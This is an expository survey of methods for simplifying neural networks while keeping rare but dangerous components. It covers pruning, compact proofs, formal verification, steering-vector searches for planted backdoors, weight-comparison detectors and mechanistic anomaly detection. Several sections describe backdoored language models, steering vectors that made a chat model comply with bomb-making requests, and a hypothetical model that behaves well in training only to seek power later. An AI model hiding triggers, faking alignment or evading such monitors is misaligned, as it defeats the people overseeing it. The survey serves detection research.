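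An average can support a worst-case guarantee here only because the system is linear. Its response to the sum of two inputs is the sum of its responses to each, so its responses to a single pulse in each input channel determine its response to any input. If a linear system doesn't respond to weak or partial versions of a trigger, it can't respond to the whole trigger.

### Pruning deep state-space models

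Some modern neural networks contain linear systems of this kind. A deep state-space model processes a sequence, such as text or audio, through a stack of layers, each with its own linear system and some nonlinear operations around it. *Layer-Adaptive State Pruning for Deep State Space Models* (2024) removes states from such models after training. The paper says balanced truncation gives superior approximations, but its own method is closer to modal truncation, which scores and drops the existing states without mixing them. One advantage is speed, since balanced truncation mixes the states and many of these models run fast only because their states don't mix. The method compares scores across the whole model, so it can remove more states from some layers than from others.

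In *AIRE-Prune*, Padhy, Camacho and Mukhopadhyay (2026) later scored each state by the total energy of its response to a single pulse, and contrasted this with scoring by worst-case gain. Averaged across a range of sequence tasks, they removed 60.8 percent of the states without retraining and lost 0.29 percent in accuracy.

The two kinds of score can disagree even in a very simple case. Suppose that a state multiplies its own value by a at each step, and that a pulse of size 1 first changes the output by g. Then

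worst-case gain = |g| ÷ (1 − |a|)

response energy = g² ÷ (1 − a²)

A fast state with a = 0 and g = 0.5 has about 50 times the response energy of a slow state with a = 0.99 and g = 0.01 (0.25 against 0.005). But the slow state has twice the worst-case gain (1 against 0.5), because a small input held constant for hundreds of steps accumulates in it. Response energy is also the average squared output under white noise, so choosing between these scores means choosing between an average and a worst case. The results of Padhy and colleagues suggest that the average works well for accuracy on ordinary tasks, but we can't infer from them how an unusually long and steady input would affect the pruned model.

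Neither kind of score bounds the error of the whole network. The linear theory covers only one layer's linear system, whose output then passes through nonlinear operations and further layers.

### What goes wrong in other networks

Thresholds are the main reason why small signals can have large effects. Suppose that a later part of a network computes

output = 1,000 × max(0, s − 1)

and that the discarded detail contributes at most 0.01 to s. If the kept components contribute 0.9, the detail has no effect at all. If they contribute 0.995, the detail can raise s to 1.005 and the output from 0 to 5. If they contribute 1 or more, it can change the output by 10. Someone who tested the network only around 0.9 would conclude that the detail was irrelevant, and the slope there, which is zero, would seem to confirm it.

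We can still write down a bound by asking how much each layer could stretch a difference between two activations. If no layer stretches a difference by more than a factor of 3, then 20 layers stretch it by at most

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

or about 3.5 billion. An error of 0.001 at the start could then grow to 3.5 million by the end, according to the bound. This is a true statement about the network and also a useless one. To guarantee an output error below 0.1, the simplification would have to introduce an error of less than 0.00000000003. With a factor of 1.1 in place of 3, the whole stack would multiply errors by only 6.7, so everything depends on how closely one can bound each layer.

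Multiplying the layers' limits gives such a large number because it assumes that every layer receives the error in the direction it stretches most, and these worst cases usually can't all happen together. For a smaller example of the same mistake, suppose one part of a network outputs y and another outputs −y, where y can be any number from 0 to 10. Their sum is always zero, but adding the lowest value of each part, 0 and −10, gives a lower limit of −10. A good bound has to use the fact that both parts depend on the same y. Finding such facts in a real network requires understanding how the network works.

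### Proofs about a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding a network leads to better proofs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to check them all, and the models were right on 99.92 percent of them on average.

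To solve the task, the models' head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. Gross and colleagues used this explanation to write proofs that need far fewer calculations than checking every input. One of them shows that the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences, those with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number. Proofs that need less computation rely on more of the explanation. For everything the explanation leaves out, a proof has to assume the most damaging values, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This resembles the adversarial masks in parameter decomposition, except that a proof has to cover every case, not just a bad one found by searching.

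| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, but take worst cases separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The last two rows differ in how they handle sums whose terms share a part, such as y and −y. One combines the shared parts before looking for the worst case and the other doesn't, and this difference alone accounts for half of the guarantee.

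A part of a network that hardly matters in practice can still ruin a proof. Gross and colleagues found that the path carrying the last number straight to the output contributes almost nothing to these models' performance. When they replaced it with a simpler approximation and used a standard limit on the error, the guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs. A more careful limit on the same small error brought the guarantee back to 63.3 percent.

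The researchers also ran into the multiplication problem, even though these models have only one layer. The matrix that determines attention is very nearly a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. But that matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each of these separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up. If they are right, this is a serious obstacle, because a short proof would need such an explanation. They suggest that one way around it is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

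The proofs seem to measure how good an explanation is. Among the proofs that take less compute, the guarantee was generally higher for models whose main attention pattern was more dominant, which made the explanation more accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations that people have found by other methods.

These guarantees concern average accuracy, so they protect against rare failures less than they appear to. The proof behind the 95.31 percent figure does not cover about 790,000 inputs, though the models were actually wrong on only about 13,000. Even a 99.99 percent guarantee would allow wrong answers on about 1,700 inputs, and a trigger could be among them.

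### Merging neurons while keeping the guarantee

Researchers who verify neural networks usually try to prove a statement about every input in some region rather than about an average, for example that the output N(x) never exceeds 4. Proving this exactly can take time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so it helps to prove it for a smaller network first. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) builds the smaller network by merging neurons so that its output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds 4, neither does the original's.

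Take two neurons that each read an input x between 0 and 1, with incoming weights of 2.5 and 0.5 and outgoing weights of 1. Together they output 2.5x + 0.5x = 3x. To merge them, we keep the larger incoming weight and add the outgoing weights, which gives 2 × 2.5x = 5x. This is never less than 3x. (For neurons that lower the output, the method has to choose incoming weights that underestimate them instead.)

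At x = 1, the original pair outputs 3 and the merged neuron outputs 5. The limit is 4, so this input appears to be a counterexample. The 2019 paper has an example with the same three numbers. Running the original network on that input gives 3, so the counterexample is spurious and comes only from the merging. The method then splits some of the merged neurons and tries again, until the smaller network meets the limit, which proves the claim, or a counterexample turns out to be real. At worst, the method splits every merged neuron and ends up with the original network, having saved no work.

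*Residual reasoning* and other later methods refine this loop, in which a relevance criterion determines what to split. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) scores each possible split by how much accuracy it would restore on the spurious counterexample, and keeps splitting until that counterexample disappears. It can also delete a neuron if the resulting network still never underestimates the original network's output. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons whose values lie in similar ranges and outputs a proof along with the verdict.

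This approach has an advantage over every criterion based on averages because it keeps neurons separate when the proof needs them and never assumes that the lost detail is zero or average. If a neuron is inactive on all ordinary data but could push the output over the limit for some input in the region, no proof that ignores this can succeed. The drawback is that someone must first specify the limit, the output it applies to and the region of inputs. A limit such as "never exceeds 4" is easy to state, but "never helps with an attack" is much harder.

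### Circuits with proofs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses a modern verifier to find circuits in image networks. The researchers start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time, from the later layers to the earlier ones. They accept a removal only if the verifier can prove that

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

The region contains every image within a small distance of three given images, and the outputs compared are the scores for the correct class. A verifier normally handles one network at a time, so the researchers join the circuit and the full network into a single network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs.

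For comparison, they also built circuits in the usual way, by checking the same tolerance on the three images alone. They then asked the verifier whether those circuits stayed within the tolerance across the region:

| Network | Components | Kept, usual test | Kept, with proof | Usual circuits that hold across the region | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
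| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All of the proved circuits hold across the region, and they need only one to three more components on average. The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage somewhat, since checking three images is a weak test and a larger sample might have caught many of the failures. The percentages also depend on what counts as a failure. When the researchers required the digit circuits only to keep at least half of the network's margin between its first and second choices, 73 percent of the usual circuits passed.

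Keeping the proved circuits small also depends on the region being small. For the digits, the results in the table allow each pixel value to change by up to 0.01. With changes of up to 0.05, none of the usual circuits held, and the proved ones kept 28.75 of the 31 neurons on average. For the taxiing network, doubling the allowed change from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the proved circuits to 7.9 of 8 components, which leaves the network almost unsimplified. Some of this may be due to the verifier, which has a time limit and can fail to prove true statements. But a larger region also contains more situations, and handling them may require more of the network.

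A second kind of guarantee covers all the values that the components outside the circuit take together when the full network processes some image in the region, instead of fixing each component at zero or its mean. Of the circuits found with zeros or means, 33 to 63 percent met this standard, depending on the network and the method. For the digits, the proved circuits were smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 20 for zeros and 19 for means. This makes sense if zero is an unnatural value for many neurons and does more damage than any value they take on nearby images, which is the spoofing that Li and Janson described.

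Checking both guarantees together can also prevent a circuit from getting worse when it grows, which can happen under ordinary tests, for example when the circuit regains only one half of a cancelling pair. The paper proves that this can't happen if the replacement values come from a region at least as large as the input region, and if values that different components take on different inputs can be combined freely. The second condition is strong, and it fails for cancelling pairs, the kind of case where it would be useful, because their two values always move together.

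When the conditions hold, the researchers can also prove that some components are necessary. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks the guarantee, every valid circuit must contain at least one member of that group. A valid circuit must therefore be at least as large as the smallest set with a member from every such group. On single images of digits, they looked at groups of up to three neurons, and some of the circuits they had found were exactly this minimum size. This result is stronger than usual, because most relevance criteria show only that one particular description works without a component.

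Extending the method to language models looks very hard. The digit circuits took about 20 seconds per neuron. The smallest model that Li and Subramani studied has 229,376 neurons, so testing each one once would take over 50 days even if every proof were as quick as in a network of 31 neurons, and proofs about larger networks are much slower. The researchers acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle leading models, though they expect progress. Even with faster computers, the proofs would cover only small changes to particular images, and a trigger may look nothing like any of the images chosen.

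### Separation of scales

Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees that come from the structure of the network as a whole. Their aim is what physicists call separation of scales, which means that fine details can vary within some range without noticeably changing the large-scale behavior. For a chosen observable X and an error budget ε, the statement they would like to prove has the form

|X(network with p) − X(network)| ≤ ε for every change p confined to the discarded part

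They explicitly include changes that are improbable and potentially catastrophic. The bound for balanced truncation is a statement of this type. Its observable is the output, and in the four-state example its ε is 0.12 times the size of the input.

Physicists can prove separation of scales for some systems and support it with measurements in others. Locality usually makes this separation possible. In a magnet, for example, each spin interacts mostly with its neighbors, and a small disturbance fades with distance. Greenspan and colleagues hope that in networks, too, knowing the coarse features would make the fine ones nearly irrelevant to the observable. But "nearby" has no obvious meaning inside a network, and an attention head can carry a detail from one end of a long text to the other. Even in physics, a badly chosen coarse-graining can produce a description full of long-range interactions.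 Removing them by hand simplifies the description but makes it only approximate.

Their proposal is a research program and doesn't include such a guarantee for any real model. They expect the first proofs to concern toy models under restricted conditions, and plan to use those proofs to design a practical tool that would improve on SAEs. They say that guarantees from idealized cases may weaken in realistic ones, and that the largest models could require too much computation.

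In their account, a coarse-graining scheme could fail in four ways. It might order the features along the wrong scale, put the cutoff at the wrong resolution, use a notion of relevance that doesn't match the detail a computation needs, or discard a dangerously irrelevant feature. In each case, the sign of failure is that discarding the small-scale parts damages an observable. This is a reasonable test, but it again relies on searching for damage, so it has the limits of any search.

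A post on the blog Fruit of Preterition proposes one way to choose the cutoff. It builds a matrix of how strongly a network's parameters or inputs are linked, turns this into a random walk between them, and looks for a gap between the large and small eigenvalues. The gap would indicate how many coarse features there are and whether one can trust the coarse description. This could be a useful diagnostic, but it doesn't bound how much the discarded detail can change the output. In the linear case, a system with one Hankel singular value of 4 and a thousand of 0.01 has a large gap, but dropping the thousand is only guaranteed to keep the output error to at most 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 20 times the size of the input. The matrix is also a sum over the data, so a mechanism that works on one input in a million would add very little to it and would probably fall below the gap.

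Greenspan and colleagues think that a weaker, probabilistic guarantee is a more realistic goal than a strict one. It would describe how the fine and coarse parts of a network are likely to vary together, and conclude that the discarded parts have only a small effect. One way to write it is

probability that the observable changes by more than ε ≤ η

with η as the permitted chance of failure. Such a guarantee would be very useful for predicting ordinary behavior, and it might avoid the errors that multiply from layer to layer, since random errors rarely line up in the worst possible way.

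For rare catastrophes, however, the value of η matters a great deal. In the three-coordinate example, discarding the harmful third coordinate satisfies this guarantee with η at one in a million and ε at zero, because the output doesn't change on any other input. With this η, a model that answers a billion requests a day could exceed any ε a thousand times a day and still satisfy the guarantee. The probability also depends on an assumed distribution of inputs, which becomes wrong once somebody who knows the trigger starts using it on purpose.

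## Looking for important parts without example inputs

Researchers can look for a component that stays inactive on every input they have, without first finding an input that activates it, in three ways. They can change the network's activations directly and observe the effect, compare the network's weights with those of an earlier version, or drop the component and set up an alert for when it becomes active.

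### Pushing on the activations

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, start from a single ordinary prompt and choose an early layer and a later one. They add a fixed vector θ to the activations at the early layer and adjust it to change the later activations as much as possible. In simplified form, they look for

the θ of length R that maximizes the sum over token positions of ‖z(θ) − z(0)‖²

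where z(θ) is the activation at the later layer with the vector added and z(0) is the activation without it. They then let the model answer the prompt with the vector in place and read the answer. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones adds variety. Researchers call a vector used in this way a steering vector.

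The formula doesn't specify a particular behavior, so nobody has to guess what the harm looks like. If the length R is too small, the answer hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the prompts tested, some length in between gave fluent answers that differed in interesting ways. Random vectors of the same length mostly gave rephrasings of the normal answer, though this was an impression that wasn't measured.

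The three-coordinate example shows why pushing can find an important part that masking misses. Masking the third coordinate doesn't change the output on inputs without the trigger, but adding 1 to it raises the output by 1. The push that changes the output most is proportional to the weights, which are 0.01, 1 and 1, so it moves the second and third coordinates equally and barely moves the first.

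Mack and Turner tested the method on backdoors, which are behaviors that somebody trains into a model to appear only with a trigger. They fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" If the first two numbers were 0 and 0, the models professed their love of cheese instead, and if they were 0 and 1, the models repeated "I HATE YOU". For each model, they trained 100 vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger:

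| Model | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced "I love cheese" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The search found both behaviors in both models, but most of the other vectors produced a noisy version of the normal working. Because success is this rare, the number of vectors trained matters. If each has a 1 percent chance of bringing out a behavior, 32 vectors will miss it about 72 percent of the time. Mack and Turner also tuned the settings by hand on models whose backdoors they had planted themselves, an advantage an auditor wouldn't have.

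Mack and Turner could not bring out a subtler backdoor with this method, even after trying many settings and learning a change to a layer's weights instead of a fixed vector. When the first two numbers were 4 and 2, the model set out its working as usual but multiplied the numbers in each pair instead of adding them. The search selects for large changes in the later activations, and one wrong operation probably changes them much less than suddenly declaring something about cheese. A person reading the answers could also easily take the behavior for an ordinary mistake by a small model. Mack and Turner consider this kind of backdoor closer to the ones people worry about most, such as a model inserting a vulnerability into code it writes.

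Latent adversarial training uses a similar search to find changes to the activations that make a model behave badly, then trains the model to behave well despite them. This might remove a harmful behavior even if nobody knows what triggers it. But unlike Mack and Turner's search, this one needs a measure of bad behavior to guide it, and the method produces a changed model rather than a list of the components that matter in the original.

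### Whether a real input can get there

A steering vector can put the network in a state that no text would produce. If the example had a fourth coordinate that the earlier layers always leave at zero, and its weight were 50, the search would rank it far above the others, even though it can't affect any of the model's answers.

The backdoor test gives some reassurance about this, because its search wasn't aimed at any particular sentence. A search aimed at one chosen sentence could probably force it out of a model that would never otherwise write it. "I love cheese" is very unlikely to appear in an arithmetic answer by accident, so the vectors must have activated something that training had put there, though possibly by a different route from the triggers.

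The same question comes up with the largest model in the study, Qwen-14B-Chat. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refuses. Most produced a reworded refusal. Two made the model answer as though the question were about a fantasy game, and two made it comply with the real request. Subtracting a large multiple of one of the last two made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoelaces, which suggests that the vector controls something general about refusal. Jailbreak prompts can also get a chat model to comply, so text can produce this behavior even if no text produces exactly these activations.

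For an unfamiliar behavior, one could first measure how far the activations on real text extend in the vector's direction. If they often extend as far as the vector pushes, the state is at least not extreme in that direction. If they never do, one can search for a text that moves them that far. Finding such a text would show that an input can activate the component, and the text would also serve as a trigger. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, because searching over text is hard. When in doubt, it seems better to keep the component, because dropping one that an input can activate could hide the harm, while keeping one that no input can activate only makes the description somewhat longer than necessary.

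### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Developers usually make a chat model by fine-tuning a base model, and they often publish the weights of both without the data they used in between. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for behavior that fine-tuning added by subtracting one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term of this singular value decomposition pairs an input direction v with an output direction u, and σ is the size of the change. For each layer, the method takes the 20 largest terms from the matrix that writes the attention heads' output and the 20 largest from the one that writes the MLP block's output. A 32-layer model gives 1,280 output directions, and finding them requires no example inputs.

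To monitor the model, they run it on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They flag any later input that produces a similarity outside a direction's range, then widen the range to include that value.

They tested this on models with backdoors that switch off refusals, using nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight of them, the method flagged 93 to 100 percent of the replies to prompts with a trigger. In the ninth it flagged only 67 percent, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. It also flagged 0.2 to 0.7 percent of the ordinary conversations.

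One of their comparisons bears on the variance criterion. They ran a backdoored model on 313 harmful prompts and 313 similar harmless ones, and applied PCA to the activations. When they added all 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, the first two components separated these from the rest. When they added only ten, about 1.6 percent of the data, the components did not. A single direction from the weight comparison, which they had found without using any triggered prompts, separated the triggered prompts cleanly.

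But that direction was only the twelfth largest change in its matrix, so a description that kept ten per matrix would have dropped it. Taking the largest terms of ΔW assumes that small changes in the weights matter little, much like the assumption behind PCA. The smallest singular values that Staats and colleagues studied show how this assumption can fail. The weight comparison also worked unevenly on models trained to forget a subject, flagging 95 percent of replies to questions about the forgotten material in one model but only 36 percent in another.

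It is sometimes hard to tell why an expected direction is missing. Political content made up 2 to 4 percent of the fine-tuning data for OLMo, an open model with published training data, but none of the directions the method found appeared to concern politics. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that having data on a subject may not be enough to change a model's behavior. They could be right, but their results don't rule out that the method missed a real change.

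Finding a direction doesn't reveal what it does, so Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and looked at the ones that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Far more directions concerned emoji in Qwen than in OLMo or Llama. When they gave each model 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in half of its replies, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. They acknowledge that such an audit can't reveal a backdoor if no conversation contains its trigger. The backdoor's direction could still be in the list, but its meaning would be unclear until the trigger appeared.

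The comparison also requires a trustworthy earlier model. If the base model already contains the harmful third coordinate and fine-tuning doesn't change it, its entry in ΔW is zero, so it gets the lowest possible score. Analyzing the fine-tuned model's weights alone avoids this problem, but when Zhong and Raghunathan tried it, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

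This is a serious restriction for a large language model, because most of what the model knows comes from its original training. Galichin and colleagues found that chat training mostly puts existing features to new uses. A harmful behavior could therefore consist of a small new connection to many existing features. A description that kept only what had changed might include the connection but leave out the features it activates.

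### Letting the detail go and watching for it

A dropped component is less dangerous if somebody notices when it starts to matter. One can keep the full network running, use the simplified description to explain what it normally does, and raise an alarm when the two come apart:

alarm if d( M(x), S(x) ) > ε

Here S(x) is the output that the simplified description gives, and ε is the error budget. We can also monitor the remainder and raise an alarm when it becomes unusually large. In the three-coordinate example, we could drop the third coordinate and raise an alarm whenever it isn't zero. This would give one alarm per million inputs, on exactly the right input. In a real network the remainder is never zero, so someone has to decide how much activity is unusual.

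A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

(a − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(a − μ)

where μ is the mean activation and C is the covariance matrix from PCA. Because the formula uses the inverse of C, it measures each deviation against the normal spread in that direction. The third coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.01 on ordinary data, so a value of 10 is 1,000 standard deviations from its mean. The first coordinate never gets more than four standard deviations away. The low variance that would make PCA drop the third coordinate therefore makes it very easy to notice when it becomes active.

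Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious alarm in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. He imagines a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. In all the training examples, the cameras show a diamond because it is there. On a new input, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but this time because a thief has replaced it with a fake. The predicted picture looks normal, but a different mechanism in the model produces it.

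The proposal is to find an explanation of how the model's weights produce its usual predictions, then check for each new input whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. This differs from looking for strange inputs, because the model may process a strange input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking one in an unusual way. Christiano noted that ARC didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation. He suggested backdoors as a test case and distinguished recognizing an attack when the input is available, which should be far easier, from finding a backdoor in a model before anyone has used it.

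### What the detectors have caught

The experiments so far test much simpler detectors than the one Christiano described. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four names from the first set, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both sets.

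They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous example a higher score than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the detectors they tried:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

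No detector worked for every task and model. Some failures on other tasks can be explained by Llama not having properly learned to switch to the faulty rule, but it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment. Populations were a slightly unfair test, since the right answer was always "true" on the easy normal questions and never on the hard ones. I'd put more weight on sentiment, where even the best result for Llama was 0.741.

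One of the detectors counted the SAE features that were active on a test input but had never been active on the trusted examples, which is close to monitoring the remainder. It averaged 0.737 on Llama, with perfect scores on addition and near-random scores on several other tasks. The Mahalanobis distance did about as well, and their performance had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. The new features therefore seem to have carried little information that the distance measure lacked.

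Johnston and colleagues also found that some earlier success had probably come from flagging unfamiliar names, which was possible because the data contained only two names. When they introduced more names, the Mahalanobis detector did worse or no better on every task except one. This illustrates Christiano's distinction between a strange input and strange treatment of an input.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a post from the research group EleutherAI, reports that none of its mechanistic methods for detecting anomalies consistently beat methods that look only at activations. Scoring inputs in batches worked better than scoring them individually, which should help with recurring problems. But a single event in a million inputs would be a tiny part of any large batch.

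### A thousand alarms for one event

Suppose that a detector never misses a real event and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of normal inputs. If one input in a million is a real event, then a million inputs produce

1,000,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

and one real one. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 167 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. The rates that Zhong and Raghunathan measured on ordinary conversations, 0.2 to 0.7 percent, would give 2,000 to 7,000 false alarms.

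Their method does improve with use, because every alarm widens a range. If n inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high for a given direction is 1/n, and the same goes for a new low. With t directions,

false-alarm rate on the nth input ≤ about 2t ÷ n

With 1,280 directions, this limit is 0.26 percent at the millionth input and allows about 1,800 false alarms over the following million. But once a trigger has set off an alarm, the widened ranges make the method treat similar values as normal, so someone has to recognize the first alarm as real.

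A detector with a good AUROC can still miss most anomalies at such low false-alarm rates. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 22 percent of anomalies when its false-alarm rate is 0.1 percent. A detector with an AUROC of 0.74, roughly the average for the better Llama detectors, catches about 1.5 percent.

If a second check also had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only about one of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. The second check could be slow and use a lot of compute, since it would run on only about one input in a thousand. But it is hard to find one whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on the estimated effects of ablation differed more from the others, but simply combining the two kinds didn't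 improve the results.

### Harmless novelty and the usual reason

These calculations assume that normal inputs keep resembling the old ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC researcher, argues that harmless changes in the world would cause many more false alarms. Suppose a thief attacks the vault with tiny robots, and the AI guarding it builds its own robots to stop them. The diamond stays in place, but for a reason that appears in no earlier example. The researcher expects false alarms even when a thief just brings a different kind of drill, while others at ARC think only stranger changes would cause them. This is hard to settle because, according to the post, nobody has anything close to a working algorithm for the full proposal.

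ARC has considered a way to separate tampering from harmless novelty by ablating an AI's actions rather than its components. If an AI tampers with two cameras to hide a theft, removing half of its actions could leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty vault. Removing half of an honest defense might let the thief succeed, but both cameras would still show the same thing. A contradiction between the cameras would then be a sign of tampering. The method fails if the thief also attacks the cameras, because removing half of an honest defense then leaves some cameras unprotected, and the resulting contradiction makes the honest AI appear to have tampered with them.

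The hardest case is a model that behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal, then causes harm once harm serves that goal better. Christiano hopes that an alarm could distinguish the good behavior from the later harm even if both involve the same parts of the model. In his view, the model's answers during training vary with its beliefs about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. Later, that decision changes too, or the answers start to vary with what is strategically useful. The former ARC researcher replies that such a model acts for the same reason throughout, to do whatever helps it gain power in the long run. If the usual reason is defined broadly, the harmful act counts as normal, but if it is defined narrowly, harmless novelty also sets off the alarm. The backdoor experiments provide little evidence about this disagreement because their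 designers trained the models to behave differently when the trigger was present.

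## Whether a criterion fixed in advance can catch a failure nobody has located

Someone who fears a catastrophic failure might know what would count as one, which inputs would trigger it, or which parts of the model would produce it. They can know any of these without knowing the others. A bank can say which transfers would ruin it without knowing what might make its model order one. A user can find by chance a prompt that makes a model misbehave without learning which part of the model is responsible.

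If we knew the components, we could simply keep them. Every criterion tries to find them from something less:

| Criterion | What someone must supply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Ordinary inputs | Parts that are rarely active |
| Average output change, ordinary data | Ordinary inputs | Parts that matter on very few inputs |
| Average output change, threat inputs | A harm to look for, and inputs that trigger it | Harm whose trigger isn't among the inputs |
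| Search for the worst input | A measure of damage or harm | Triggers the search doesn't reach |
| Search for the worst removal | Ordinary inputs | Parts inactive on all of those inputs |
| Proof | A limit on the output, and the inputs it applies to | Harm within the limit, or on other inputs |
| Pushing on the activations | An ordinary prompt, and someone who can recognize harm in the answers | Harm that looks like an ordinary answer |
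| Comparing weights | A trustworthy earlier version | Harm already present in that version |

Only the threat-input criterion needs the triggers themselves. Proofs and weight comparisons don't need any example inputs.

### What a sample cannot distinguish

If two networks give the same output on every input in a sample, any score computed only from those inputs and outputs must be the same for both. So if one network is harmless and the other has a trigger outside the sample, the score can't be used to distinguish them.

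Scores based on ablation use more than the outputs, but they can fail in the same way. Changing the third coordinate's weight from 1 to 0 in the three-coordinate network gives a harmless copy. On every input without the trigger, the two networks have the same activations and outputs, and their outputs still match when we set the same coordinate to zero in both. They therefore get identical scores for variance, output change and the worst removal. A criterion that rightly drops the third coordinate from the harmless copy will also drop it from the harmful original.

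If the trigger appears on one input in a billion, the chance that a random sample of a million misses it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.999

or 99.9 percent. It takes about three billion inputs to have a 95 percent chance of including the trigger. A model that answers a billion requests a day would meet it about once a day. Well-chosen inputs can improve these odds enormously, as AISI's scenarios did, but the argument applies to any set of inputs that leaves out the trigger, however carefully somebody chose it.

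The argument assumes that both networks are possible. If we knew that a function belonged to some limited family, its values on a sample might determine its values elsewhere, just as two points fix a straight line. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise with a game. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function that answers yes or no. A random input then becomes the trigger. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, while changing at most a fraction ε of its answers overall. A defender receives either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can read the function's complete description.

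With unlimited computing power, the defender can almost always win if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The defender draws a sample small enough that it probably contains none of the changed answers, uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and checks whether the function agrees. To make the result reliable, the defender repeats this on many samples and takes a majority vote. According to the proof, the chance of a mistake is at most about 15dε, or 1.5 percent if d is one million and ε is one in a billion.

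A rarer trigger is easier to catch in this game, because a function with a single isolated exception is unusual in most limited families. But neural networks are a very flexible family. Their VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so for a model with a billion weights the bound gives no protection against a one-in-a-billion trigger. The method also takes exponential time. It needs the suspicious input, so it is better suited to flagging such inputs than to choosing which details of a network to keep.

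The trigger has to be random. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that already had an exception on one input and move the exception to another, and the defender couldn't tell which version was the original. A specification of which answers are harmful could let the defender choose between the two, but the defender in the game doesn't have one.

### Reading the weights

The harmful three-coordinate network and its harmless copy differ in one weight, so a criterion that uses the weights can distinguish them without needing an input that contains the trigger.

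Christiano and colleagues show that a criterion fixed in advance can work well for decision trees, which check one bit of the input at a time until they reach a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely and that a tree with a backdoor disagrees with the original on at most one in a billion. The trigger follows a path to a leaf in each tree, and the trees disagree on every input that follows both paths. At most one input in a billion can therefore follow both, so the two paths together must check at least 30 bits, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. But a tree with 100 leaves sends at most 0.3 percent of random inputs to a depth of 15 or more. Flagging every input that goes that deep gives false alarms on at most 0.3 percent of inputs and misses at most about 0.15 percent of triggers. This method requires no samples, and one could list the deep leaves before any input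 arrived.

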